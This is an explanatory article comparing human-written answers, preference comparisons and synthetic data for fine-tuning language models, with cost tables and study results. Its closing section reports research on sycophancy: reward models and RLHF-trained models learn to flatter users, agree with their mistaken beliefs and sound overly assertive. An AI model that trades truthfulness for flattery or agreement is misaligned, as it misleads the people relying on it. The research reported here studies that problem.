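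In one study, 16 participants each supplied four emails and then judged new ones from several systems. DITTO, using a 7-billion-parameter model, won 72.1% of its head-to-head comparisons, compared with 60.1% for SFT on the same emails and 48.1% for GPT-4 with the emails in its prompt.

To compare DITTO directly with ordinary preference data, one of the researchers wrote four emails and judged 500 pairs of model-written ones. DPO on pairs from the original model never came close to matching DITTO. When the team first fine-tuned the model on the four emails, which brought the pairs closer to the target style, DPO still needed more than 500 comparisons to match DITTO. That is more than a hundred comparisons for each written email, although Shaikh and colleagues more cautiously describe the advantage as "an order of magnitude".

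The first set of pairs probably failed because so few of the original model's answers resembled what the researcher wanted. Writing is also usually faster, since 500 comparisons at 30 seconds each take more than four hours, and few people need that long to write four emails.

The exact ratio is not very reliable, because it comes from one person, one small model and win rates on 20 samples. It also concerns style, which a few pages of someone's writing show very well. A general assistant has to please many people on many subjects, which four answers could not cover.

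### Splitting the same number of examples

For more general tasks, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) provide the fullest evidence in *Balancing the Budget*. They fixed the total number of training examples, at sizes from 100 to 20,000 per task, and varied the share used for SFT from none to all in steps of a quarter. The remaining examples were comparisons for DPO. For example, with 10,000 examples and a quarter for SFT, a model would train on 2,500 answers and then on 7,500 comparisons.

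The study took more than 1,000 training runs. Most used Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, and the researchers checked the results on smaller models from the same families, down to about 1 billion parameters. Replacing DPO with another preference method gave similar patterns.

| Task | Answers for SFT | Comparisons | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising | Reddit users' summaries of their own posts | People's choices between summaries | Win rate against a reference summary |
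| Helpfulness | Best-rated answers in the HelpSteer datasets | Best-rated against worst-rated answers in the same datasets | Win rate against a reference answer |
| Following instructions | Synthetic | Synthetic | Share of instructions followed |
| School maths | Solutions by GPT-4o with the right final answer | A small model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | Share of problems solved |

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, a mixture of SFT examples and comparisons did best, and the best share for comparisons tended to grow with the budget. Three comparisons for every SFT example often gave the best results. On summarising, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT, so a poor split could waste most of a budget. Adding comparisons helped least in maths, where even the best mixture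 was only modestly better than SFT alone.

This pattern fits both the earlier arithmetic, in which written answers lose their advantage as a model improves, and the Llama 2 team's shift to comparisons.

But the study is weaker evidence about *human-written* answers than its title suggests. Two of the four tasks used only synthetic data. The helpfulness task used HelpSteer2, in which people rated answers written mostly by models. Only the summarising task used answers written mostly by people, and these were the same casual Reddit summaries as in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment. With better summaries, it might have been worth spending a larger share of the budget on written answers. The results are therefore better evidence about how to divide examples between SFT and DPO than about how to divide money between writers and judges.

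### Why do some written answers have to come first?

Although comparisons are good value in large budgets, spending the whole budget on them usually worked badly. Applying DPO directly to a base model improved the smallest models little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in maths. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the *cold-start problem*.

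They found that a small amount of SFT largely solved it. They fixed the total at 10,000 examples and used 10%, 1% or none of them for SFT before DPO. Using no more than 10% for SFT improved maths results by 15–20%, while instruction following improved more gradually.

The researchers read 50 of the models' maths answers to find out why. The training data used a fixed format of numbered steps, but the base model often replied with only a number. After DPO alone, the model attempted some reasoning but still didn't follow the format, and its replies averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 for the training solutions. After training on 1,000 SFT examples and then 9,000 comparisons, its replies averaged 446 characters.

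In one problem, the task is to find the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. The base model answered $200. After DPO alone, the model began to set up equations but then kept repeating the same line. After SFT alone, it laid out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. The model trained with both gave the correct answer, $104. One problem is weak evidence, but it illustrates how SFT could supply the form of an answer and comparisons could then improve its content.

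The base model probably struggled because it was also DPO's reference model, so training penalised large departures from it. If the base model seldom writes step-by-step solutions, learning to write them requires a large departure. Weakening the penalty improved the maths scores slightly, which supports this explanation. Running SFT first brings the reference model close to the desired format, so DPO needs to change the model less.

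The source of the comparisons may also have made the cold start worse. In the maths task, a Llama model that had already undergone SFT wrote both solutions in each pair, so the comparisons were not on-policy for a base model. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers can work without any SFT, as it has for some recent reasoning models.

Even then, a few written answers can help. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment on predicting protein functions, with 20,000 examples divided between SFT and reinforcement learning. Scores are F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

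| Share for SFT | F1 on familiar kinds of protein problem | F1 on unfamiliar kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.94 |

SFT alone did worse than reinforcement learning alone. The best split in the experiment was one SFT example to four others, which is close to the one-to-three split that often worked best in the budget study, although the experiment did not involve human comparisons.

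### What $10,000 buys

The splits so far count examples, which treats a written answer and a comparison as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per written example, and the $0.67 that another team paid per comparison. They leave out the cost of training because it is far smaller than the cost of the data. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour.

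Suppose a developer has $10,000, pays $1.00 per answer and $0.67 per comparison, and spends a quarter of the money on answers. That buys 2,500 answers and about 11,200 comparisons, so answers make up 18% of the examples. To get one answer for every three comparisons, the developer would have to spend a third of the money on answers, which would buy about 3,300 answers and leave enough for 10,000 comparisons.

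The budget study suggests that a split like this would beat spending everything on answers. If the answers average 300 tokens, they contain over a million bits, while 11,200 comparisons at the agreement rate of InstructGPT's contractors contain about 4,000. The study's result, despite this gap, is good evidence against using the number of bits to judge the value of data.

These prices also vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates $0.10 to $0.70 for each human comparison, which took its annotators between ten seconds and five minutes. Some annotators were members of the research team working without pay, so hiring people for the same work might cost more. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which matches human and synthetic data by cost, assumes $1.30 per comparison, based on 2022 crowdworker prices. At $0.10 each, the developer's remaining $7,500 would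 buy 75,000 comparisons.

Written answers can cost far more than $1.00, which pays for only two minutes of work at the $30 an hour that DITTO's participants received. An expert who spends half an hour on a proof or a legal question will charge many times $1.00. Leading developers rarely disclose what they pay, so the budget study assumed that written answers cost five or ten times as much as comparisons. The table applies those ratios to the same $10,000, with comparisons still at $0.67, near the top of the 2025 range.

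| Price of a written answer | Answers from a quarter of the budget | Comparisons from the rest | Share of the budget needed for 1,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | 2,500 | 11,200 | 10% |
| $3.35 (assumed, five times a comparison) | 750 | 11,200 | 34% |
| $6.70 (assumed, ten times a comparison) | 370 | 11,200 | 67% |

As answers become more expensive, the developer should buy fewer of them, but won't necessarily spend a smaller share of the budget on them. If a model needs 1,000 answers to learn the format of a task, they will take two thirds of the budget at the highest price. If 100 are enough, as they were for format in the 2024 experiments, they will take less than 7%. In their simulations, Raghavendra and colleagues found that at most prices it was better to spend more on comparisons after some initial SFT. Spending mainly on answers made sense only for small budgets,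 or when an answer cost much less than a comparison.

Economists would express the general rule in terms of the last unit of money spent. Let $P$ be the model's performance, $n_a$ and $n_c$ the numbers of answers and comparisons, and $k_a$ and $k_c$ their prices. If the developer buys some of each, the best split satisfies

$$\frac{1}{k_a}\frac{\partial P}{\partial n_a} = \frac{1}{k_c}\frac{\partial P}{\partial n_c}.$$

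A human-written answer that costs ten times as much as a comparison is worth buying only if it improves the model at least ten times as much. The first answers may well do that because of the cold-start problem, but the three-thousandth probably will not.

The calculation assumes that only written answers become more expensive. But a question that needs an expert to answer it may also need an expert to judge the answers, which would raise both prices. At ten times the original prices, $10,000 buys only 250 answers and about 1,120 comparisons. SFT alone did best below 1,000 examples, and this total is not far above that, so a developer who needs experts for both tasks may do better to buy only answers.

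The price per comparison also leaves out some of the cost of getting reliable comparisons. If three people judge each pair, as in many filtered datasets, a $0.67 comparison costs $2.01, about twice the price of a $1.00 answer. Discarding unreliable work raises the cost further. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a small contract for human preference data as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches while they and the annotators settle the instructions, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

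Timing also matters more for comparisons. They should be on-policy, so a team must have its training and evaluation systems ready when the data arrive, or the data will go out of date as the model changes. Written answers can wait, because SFT does not depend on what the model would have written. Lambert's account suggests that comparisons may cost a small team without these systems considerably more than the price per item.

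### How much does the exact split matter?

The budget study has other limits besides its reliance on synthetic data. All its models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and it used only offline methods, in which the comparisons stay fixed while the model changes. It trained models for one task at a time. A general assistant has to learn many tasks and might need some written answers for each, so the threshold of 1,000 examples may apply to a single skill rather than a whole assistant. The researchers also assumed that the prompts already existed, although writing good ones costs money.

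Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, relaxed some of these limits. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on the same four kinds of task, with DPO and also with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model learns from scores on groups of its own answers. They looked for every split that performed nearly as well as the best one, rather than for the best one alone.

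For models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, splits covering 55–75% of the possible range came within 10% of the best result on most tasks. A developer who chose an even split when a 25/75 split was best would often have lost little. But a loss of up to 10% can still matter. If a model trained on the best split solves 80% of a set of maths problems, one that solves 72% is still within 10% of the best result.

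The range of acceptable splits generally widened with model size. Wang and colleagues caution that this is partly because larger models score higher, so the same percentage allows a bigger drop in points. In maths, the range also widened as the price of an answer rose, up to ten times that of a comparison. They left the option of no SFT out of this price test because it had consistently done worse. When the range is wide, the exact split matters less, and a developer can reasonably choose one on practical grounds, such as whether good writers are available.

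Wang and colleagues suggest that developers who want more precision first test five splits on the smallest model in the same family, using the full budget. The developers then keep the splits that perform within 5–10% of the best and use the middle of the remaining range for the large model. In tests on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method gave an acceptable split 94% of the time with the 5% limit and 97% with the 10% limit.

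A developer who has not yet bought the data would have to spend twice the planned budget to run the trial, because one of its five splits consists entirely of answers and another entirely of comparisons. A smaller pilot would cost less, but Wang and colleagues found results below 5,000 examples too noisy for their analysis. The method therefore suits developers who already own plenty of data or can find cheap substitute data for the trial. Others could buy in stages, starting with a few hundred written answers and testing on the actual task after each batch whether more answers or some comparisons help more.

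## Which parts of the data still need a person?

The $10,000 in the last section went entirely to people, but a developer can now have a model write the prompts, write the answers or judge them. Early RLHF teams did not have that option. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that models became reliable enough to produce and check training data only at about the level of GPT-4. Models have replaced people most fully in writing answers. Experiments on prompts and judgements conflict, partly because few of them change only one part of the data at a time.

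### Who should write the prompts?

A fair test keeps the answering model fixed and changes only the source of the prompts. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They took 453,889 opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection, and had open models write new answers. They compared the result with Magpie, a family of datasets in which models wrote both the prompts and the answers. Magpie's developers gave a chat model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generated a plausible request.

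The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on each dataset and tested each resulting model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations in which GPT-4 scores the replies from 1 to 10.

| Model that wrote the answers | Examples in each dataset | Score with model-written prompts | Score with human prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

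The gain with human prompts was 0.6 to 0.7 points here. Some of that gain may come from selection, because the team matched the dataset sizes by keeping the highest-rated examples from its own larger pool, roughly the top ninth in the first row.

With the full datasets, human prompts also did better on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 base models, although a larger model had answered them. The exception was a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which scored 6.49 with human prompts and 6.85 with Magpie's. With human prompts, it did better on the first turn of each conversation but much worse on the second, probably because only the Magpie dataset in that test contained follow-up questions.

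The answers mattered far more than the prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M also contains the replies people received from 25 chatbots in 2023. When Ma and colleagues trained the Llama model on the best of those replies, it scored 4.15. Training it on new answers to the same collection of prompts raised the score to 6.82. A company with an old log of user requests can therefore get a lot out of it by replacing the old replies with new ones.

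Users wrote these prompts for their own purposes, so nobody paid for them. Similar logs are scarce in most other languages, so the team machine-translated the English prompts into Japanese and had models answer in Japanese. Models trained on this data followed Japanese requests well but lacked knowledge specific to Japanese culture, presumably because English-speaking users had seldom asked about it.

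*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) found that synthetic prompts can beat human-written ones. The human prompts came from WildChat, another collection of real conversations with chatbots. To make each synthetic prompt, a model read two WildChat prompts of the same kind, listed what they had in common, then planned and wrote a new one.

The researchers also filtered the prompts. A model answered each prompt several times, a reward model scored the answers, and the lowest score became the prompt's rating. The idea is that a confusing request will usually produce at least one bad answer. They kept the highest-rated of every 32 synthetic prompts.

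An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model then generated 64 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked a winner and a loser, and the team trained the chat model on 5,000 such pairs with DPO. Each score below is the average of the chat model's win rates on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each judged by two versions of GPT-4. The chat model scored 27.1 before this training.

| Source of the prompts | Unfiltered | Filtered |
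| --- | --- | --- |
| People (WildChat) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| A model, without planning | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| A model, with planning | 53.9 | 54.7 |

The widest gap was between filtered synthetic prompts, which scored 54.7, and raw human prompts, which scored 46.8. When both were filtered, the synthetic prompts' lead shrank to four points. Without the planning step, filtered human prompts did better than filtered synthetic ones. Filtering helped the human prompts most, which Yu and colleagues attribute to human data being noisier.

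Even the "unfiltered" synthetic prompts benefited from some selection, because the model that wrote them imitated 4,000 WildChat prompts, out of 20,000, that had passed a similar filter. So people still chose the topics, and the model wrote cleaner variations on their prompts.

Synthetic problems had a larger lead in reasoning. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter base model on 893 problems from a curated set, and it averaged 44.6% on four maths and science tests. Training on the same number of synthetic problems gave 54.2%. The curated problems were deliberately difficult, and a small model learns little from problems it almost never solves, so the gap may be due more to difficulty than to who wrote the problems.

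These findings fit with Ma's better than they appear to. Magpie's prompts were generated without human examples, while the successful prompts in *CoT-Self-Instruct* were generated from them. The two teams also used different training methods, so the comparison is loose. But both results suggest that a developer needs a good sample of what real people ask, which a model can then expand.

A larger comparison seems to favour synthetic prompts more strongly. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on up to 230,000 examples from each of 14 existing datasets and their own new one. Averaged over eight abilities, the model scored 51.7 with WildChat, 54.6 with Magpie and 57.8 with the new dataset. The base model already scored 50.7, so WildChat's human prompts seem to have added only one point.

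But ChatGPT wrote WildChat's answers, and other models wrote Magpie's. Ma's experiment shows how much old answers can lower a score, so WildChat's low score is not evidence that its prompts are poor.

People contributed to the new dataset differently, by writing its source documents. A model chose web texts on the humanities and social sciences, tidied them, and wrote a request that each text would answer. It then answered each request with the text provided as input. Adding this step raised the average from 55.2 to 57.8. Peng and colleagues also tried using the documents themselves as answers, but found them unsuitable.

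### Why do model-written answers often train better?

The most obvious reason to stop having people write answers is quality, as the Llama 2 team's decision to do so suggested. Another reason is length. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, the 2025 reasoning dataset OpenThoughts 3 has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 tokens per example, while InstructGPT's written answers averaged about 44 tokens. A person writing a thousand words of careful working an hour would need about six hours to produce one example of OpenThoughts 3's average length.

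A less obvious reason is that some correct answers suit a particular model better than others. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, tested this with a method they call GRAPE:

1. Collect answers to each prompt from several models.
2. Where the answers can be checked, discard the wrong ones.
3. Have the base model compute how probable it finds each remaining answer.
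4. Keep the most probable answer and train on it with ordinary SFT.

The study used about 80,800 problems in maths, coding and logic, with answers from six models, the strongest of which was Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives average scores on maths and coding tests.

| Base model | Answers from the strongest model | Three times as many answers, chosen at random | Answers the base model found most probable |
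| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

The most probable answers gave the best results every time. They led the strongest model's answers by about 3 to 5 points, except with Qwen2.5, where the lead was 13.8 points. About three quarters of that lead came from four maths scores.

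This may work because SFT produces the largest updates on tokens to which the model assigned low probability. If a correct answer is worded in an unfamiliar way, much of the training goes into changing the model's wording, and Zhang and colleagues argue that large changes of this kind can damage what it learned earlier. When the wording is familiar, more of the training goes into the reasoning.

The method also worked on existing data. The team pooled the answers that two open projects, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, had gathered for the same prompts, and selected from those. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the selected answers beat Tülu 3's SFT model by 3.5 points, with a third of the data and half as many passes over it.

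GRAPE did not compare human answers with model answers, because models had written the new candidates. Its finding is still a plausible part of the explanation. People write in many different voices, while text by one chat model is often easy for another model to predict. A base model may therefore have more to adjust to in a set of human answers, even if every answer is good.

Probability is also a bad guide when the model lacks the relevant facts. If a shop accepts returns for 45 days, a base model may still assign a higher probability to an answer that says 30, and GRAPE would then pick the wrong answer unless someone had checked the facts. The GRAPE paper advises against the extreme of training a base model only on its own answers, which could reinforce its biases.

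A related worry is *model collapse*. If developers repeatedly train models on other models' output, rare facts and styles drop out and small mistakes build up. Lambert thinks this is mostly a problem with unfiltered text from a single model. He says developers can largely avoid it by using several models, removing duplicates, filtering for quality and mixing in some human text. Human writing would then still be useful for its variety, even where each piece is no better than a model's.

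Expert writers have a smaller role than they used to. In Interconnects' 2026 *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert tells Timbers, a former colleague, that known recipes no longer use much human-written data for SFT. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems but gives no figures for how often laboratories hire people to write answers to them.

At that level, a laboratory may have no stronger model to copy, but it does not always turn to an expert. The software company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 partly on the model's own work. When a judge model detected a common bug, it inserted a hint into the text. Cursor then trained Composer to continue the text without the hint the way it had with the hint. This method needs a judge that can detect the mistake, which may be easier to find than a person who can write the whole program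 correctly.

People are also still the natural source of information no model could know, such as a firm's internal rules, and of examples of one person's style, as in DITTO.

### Ten thousand human examples or a hundred thousand synthetic ones?

Banerjee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the cost of preference data. They collected preferences from people and from models on the same budget, then compared the models trained on each dataset.

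The price of $1.30 for a human example comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot. The project cost at least $60,000 and produced between 39,000 and 45,000 examples. The price is only a rough guide because the crowdworkers were writing attacks on a model, not comparing ordinary answers.

A synthetic example cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarising. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations, posts and candidate answers, using a different persona each time for variety. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, compared each pair of answers 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict decided which answer was preferred. This repeated judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data. With one verdict per pair, a helpfulness example would have cost about a twentieth of a cent.

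| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic examples (helpfulness) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on each pair's preferred answer, then with DPO on the pairs. The human data were Stiennon's Reddit comparisons for summarising, and two other datasets plus the general part of HelpSteer3 for helpfulness. For 2,048 prompts, a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each trained model's answers with reference answers.

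| Task | Base model | Synthetic data, up to $1,000 | Human data at $13,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | Levelled off within a few hundred dollars | Beat the best synthetic result |
| Helpfulness | Qwen2.5 7B | Levelled off within a few hundred dollars | Beat the best synthetic result |
| Helpfulness | Olmo 3 7B | Win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000 | Did not catch up |
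| Summarising | Llama 3.1 8B | Best win rate 72% | Best win rate 59% |
| Summarising | Qwen2.5 7B | Best result well above the human data's | Win rate 52% |
| Summarising | Olmo 3 7B | Most of the gain came within $100 | Did not catch up |

Human data never outperformed synthetic data at the same cost. On helpfulness, it gave better results for only two of the three models, and only at more than ten times the largest synthetic budget. But the synthetic results stopped improving long before $1,000, while the human data in HelpSteer3 was still producing gains at $13,000. The team suggests that the synthetic results levelled off because one small model wrote all the data, so further examples added little new.

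Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. Qwen2.5 could already summarise fairly well before any fine-tuning, with a win rate of 41%. This fell to 20% after training on 230 human examples. It took about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to return to 41%, and 12,000 examples raised it only to 53%.

Mixing human and synthetic data did not help either. The researchers spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. At 95%, they still got nearly seven synthetic helpfulness examples for every human one. On average over two runs, no mixture beat the better source alone. With the mixtures, Llama's win rate on summarising was between 52% and 56%, lower than with synthetic data alone, so adding thousands of dollars' worth of human data made the model worse.

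One human dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), did badly at every budget. It takes its comparisons from Reddit votes. A comment counts as the winner if it gets more votes than an earlier one on the same post. All three models trained on SHP did worse than the base model they started from. The problem remained even when Banerjee and colleagues restricted the data to four serious question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs in which one comment had more than twice the other's score, and took one pair per post.

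The researchers suspect that forum votes reward jokes and early visibility as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments are a poor model for an assistant's replies. SHP's voters weren't asked which comment was more helpful, so the term "human preferences" can cover very different kinds of data. Anthropic's helpfulness data fell between SHP and HelpSteer3. This result calls for some caution because, according to an appendix to the study, Anthropic's data was used only for testing and as a template.

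### What was the money really buying?

The human and synthetic datasets in the budget comparison differed in their prompts, answers and judgements, so the results cannot show that a model judges better than a person.

The answers are the most likely source of the problem. The models were trained on the preferred answers with SFT before DPO, so answer quality affected both stages. The Reddit comparisons contain summaries written by people and by OpenAI models from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. Even a perfect human judge can only choose the better of two old summaries. To isolate the effect of who judges, researchers could have people and a model judge the same pairs, then train a separate model on each set of judgements.

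The helpfulness test also slightly favored the synthetic data. Its prompts and reference answers came from Anthropic's dataset, and the generating model saw a conversation from that dataset as an example of format and length. This cannot fully explain why the synthetic data did better than Anthropic's own data, which had the same advantage.

Training time is a bigger concern. Every dataset got two passes in batches of 16, so the model was updated about ten times on the 76 human examples and more than 12,000 times on the 98,000 synthetic ones. A developer with only 76 examples would normally make more passes, since each one takes little compute. The poor results for small human datasets may partly reflect a lack of training, so the $13,000 results are a better test of what human data can do.

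A model also judged the results, and models can share biases that people do not have. As a check, two of the study's researchers, rather than ordinary users, judged 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the model 72% and 76% of the time. On summarising, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the model 78% and 66% of the time. The model seems about as good a judge as another person, but with only 50 comparisons per task, each figure could be off by 12 points or more.

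The price of human data matters more than the study by Banerjee and colleagues suggests. They redrew their results for prices between $1.00 and $1.60 per comparison, and little changed. But the Skywork-Reward-V2 estimate starts at $0.10. At that price, 10,000 human comparisons would cost $1,000, and on helpfulness they would beat the best synthetic result within that budget for two of the three models. Lambert, however, puts the 2026 price of a human preference at about $1 and sometimes above $10, which would make the human data look far worse.

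The broad conclusion still seems right for a small team training a small model. A few hundred dollars of synthetic data is a good first purchase, and a few hundred human comparisons are unlikely to match it. The study is much weaker evidence about what a large laboratory should buy.

### Should people judge only the hard cases?

A developer can use both people and a model to judge the same dataset. Lambert cites studies by Miranda and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues which found that sending a set of difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model worked best on broad sets of tests that include reasoning.

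Labels could be more accurate if people judged the hard pairs and a model judged the easy ones. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pairs are hard. A model judge is right on 95% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones, while people are right on 90% of the easy pairs and 80% of the hard ones.

| Who judges | Correct verdicts | Cost at the study's prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model judges every pair | 88% | about $100 |
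| People judge every pair | 88% | $13,000 |
| People judge the hard pairs, the model the rest | 92% | about $2,700 |

The mixtures that failed in the budget study are not evidence against this, because they combined two separate datasets in one training run without selecting the human examples for difficulty. The study itself suggests that a small amount of targeted human data might succeed where its mixtures failed.

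The difficulty is finding the hard pairs. One method that takes little effort would be to ask the model about each pair several times and send people the pairs on which its verdicts differ. In the budget study, a verdict matched the majority verdict an average of 92% of the time for helpfulness and 88% for summarising, so this method would find some pairs. But it would miss pairs on which the model makes the same mistake every time, which can happen even when it is asked 32 times.

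Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisier than a model's but less biased. Annotators' independent mistakes tend to cancel as the dataset grows, but if a model judge always favours long answers, training on more of its labels reinforces that preference. If people review only the uncertain pairs, they will catch the noise but miss the bias, so some of the human budget should probably go to pairs chosen at random.

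The rule is only approximate, since people share biases too, such as the crowdworkers' liking for dead web links. People are also most likely to disagree on hard pairs, so the targeted human comparisons may be the least reliable in the dataset and may each need several annotators.

Some preference data are made without a judge. According to Timbers in the Interconnects conversation, the Olmo 3 team paired answers from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and treated the larger model's answer as the winner. The larger model's answer will sometimes be worse, but this method requires no work beyond generating the answers. DITTO used a similar shortcut.

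### Why do laboratories still value human preferences?

Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, while one study found that synthetic data outperformed human data at every equal budget. Both can be true, because a laboratory's situation differs from the researchers' in several ways.

A large laboratory can afford to buy human data where it still brings gains after the results from synthetic data have levelled off. It may also be training the best model available, in which case there is no stronger model to use as a judge. In Lambert's view, models generally replace people where the models have become more reliable, while people remain important for the most difficult problems and for establishing which answers are correct.

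Lambert suggests that the advantage could come from the prompts, or from what users reveal through their behaviour, such as asking for an answer again, rather than from the judgements. A company with millions of users collects both in the course of business. This would fit Ma's finding that real users' requests make good training prompts. A rival could not easily buy or copy those requests.

The claim that laboratories value human data can also be overstated. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert says that some human preference data are probably still in use but guesses that synthetic data now play a much bigger part. Reward models trained on preferences are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning, and DPO has disappeared from most leading recipes since DeepSeek R1.

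Timbers suspects that some of this is fashion. He points to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers kept a traditional RLHF stage and saw very large gains from it. Those gains are evidence for preference fine-tuning, but not necessarily for human judges, since NVIDIA's teams have used both AI and human feedback, including human comparisons bought from the data company Scale AI.

Lambert acknowledges that no study has mapped where human judgements beat a model's across different fields. Academic researchers can rarely afford enough good human data, and the laboratories that can afford it rarely publish the comparison. Lambert advises newcomers to start with feedback from models and expects them to add human feedback as their operations grow. It is also unclear whether human data give developers finer control over a product's behaviour, including its personality.

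Whatever the source of the training data, people still have to check how often the judge model's verdicts match their own. If the agreement rate is about 75%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 290 comparisons, which would cost less than $400 at $1.30 each.

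## What does each kind of data teach a model about human values?

A judge model that always matched people's verdicts would also repeat their mistakes. The harm from those mistakes depends on whether they are random or mostly in the same direction.

### Why shared errors matter more than random ones

Random errors average out as a dataset grows, but shared errors do not. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one flatters the user and annotators choose it 55% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, they are behaving as if flattery were worth 0.2 points. Call this shared error $b$. If a reward model estimates the difference from $n$ verdicts, its expected squared error is about

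$$b^2 + \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the chance that annotators choose the flattering answer. More data shrinks only the second term. After 100 verdicts, the standard error is 0.2, as large as the shared error, so the reward model may not pick up the pattern at all. After 10,000 it is 0.02, and the model has learned quite precisely to give flattery 0.2 points that it does not deserve.

Agreement rates will not reveal the problem, but researchers can look for it by searching existing comparisons for patterns in what people chose, or by building pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

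### Length, confidence and flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The team had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's existing helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used these features to predict which answer the crowdworkers had chosen.

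Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer the crowdworkers preferred, though it was not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points, with the others held equal. Because the crowdworkers rewarded both truthfulness and agreement with the user, a reward model trained on their choices would learn to trade one off against the other.

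*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how annotators judged generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their reports of errors. Developers therefore cannot fully correct for this bias by asking annotators to mark errors separately. The study also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models disproportionately more assertive.

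In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers by having a model rewrite existing answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. A second rewrite removed the added feature, so both answers in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority verdicts with those of reward models.

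The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. On average, people slightly disliked the five features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but the correlation was +0.36 for one strong reward model.

The training data may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. The slight lean towards jargon could have come from something else the winning answers shared, such as more detail, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon itself. If so, a reward model can acquire a bias that the annotators never had.

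Agreement with the user is harder to assess than jargon, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore had a model grade whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows the share of pairs in which the winning answer agreed with the user more than the losing answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less. A positive number means that the winning answer was more often the more agreeable one.

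| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's data | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

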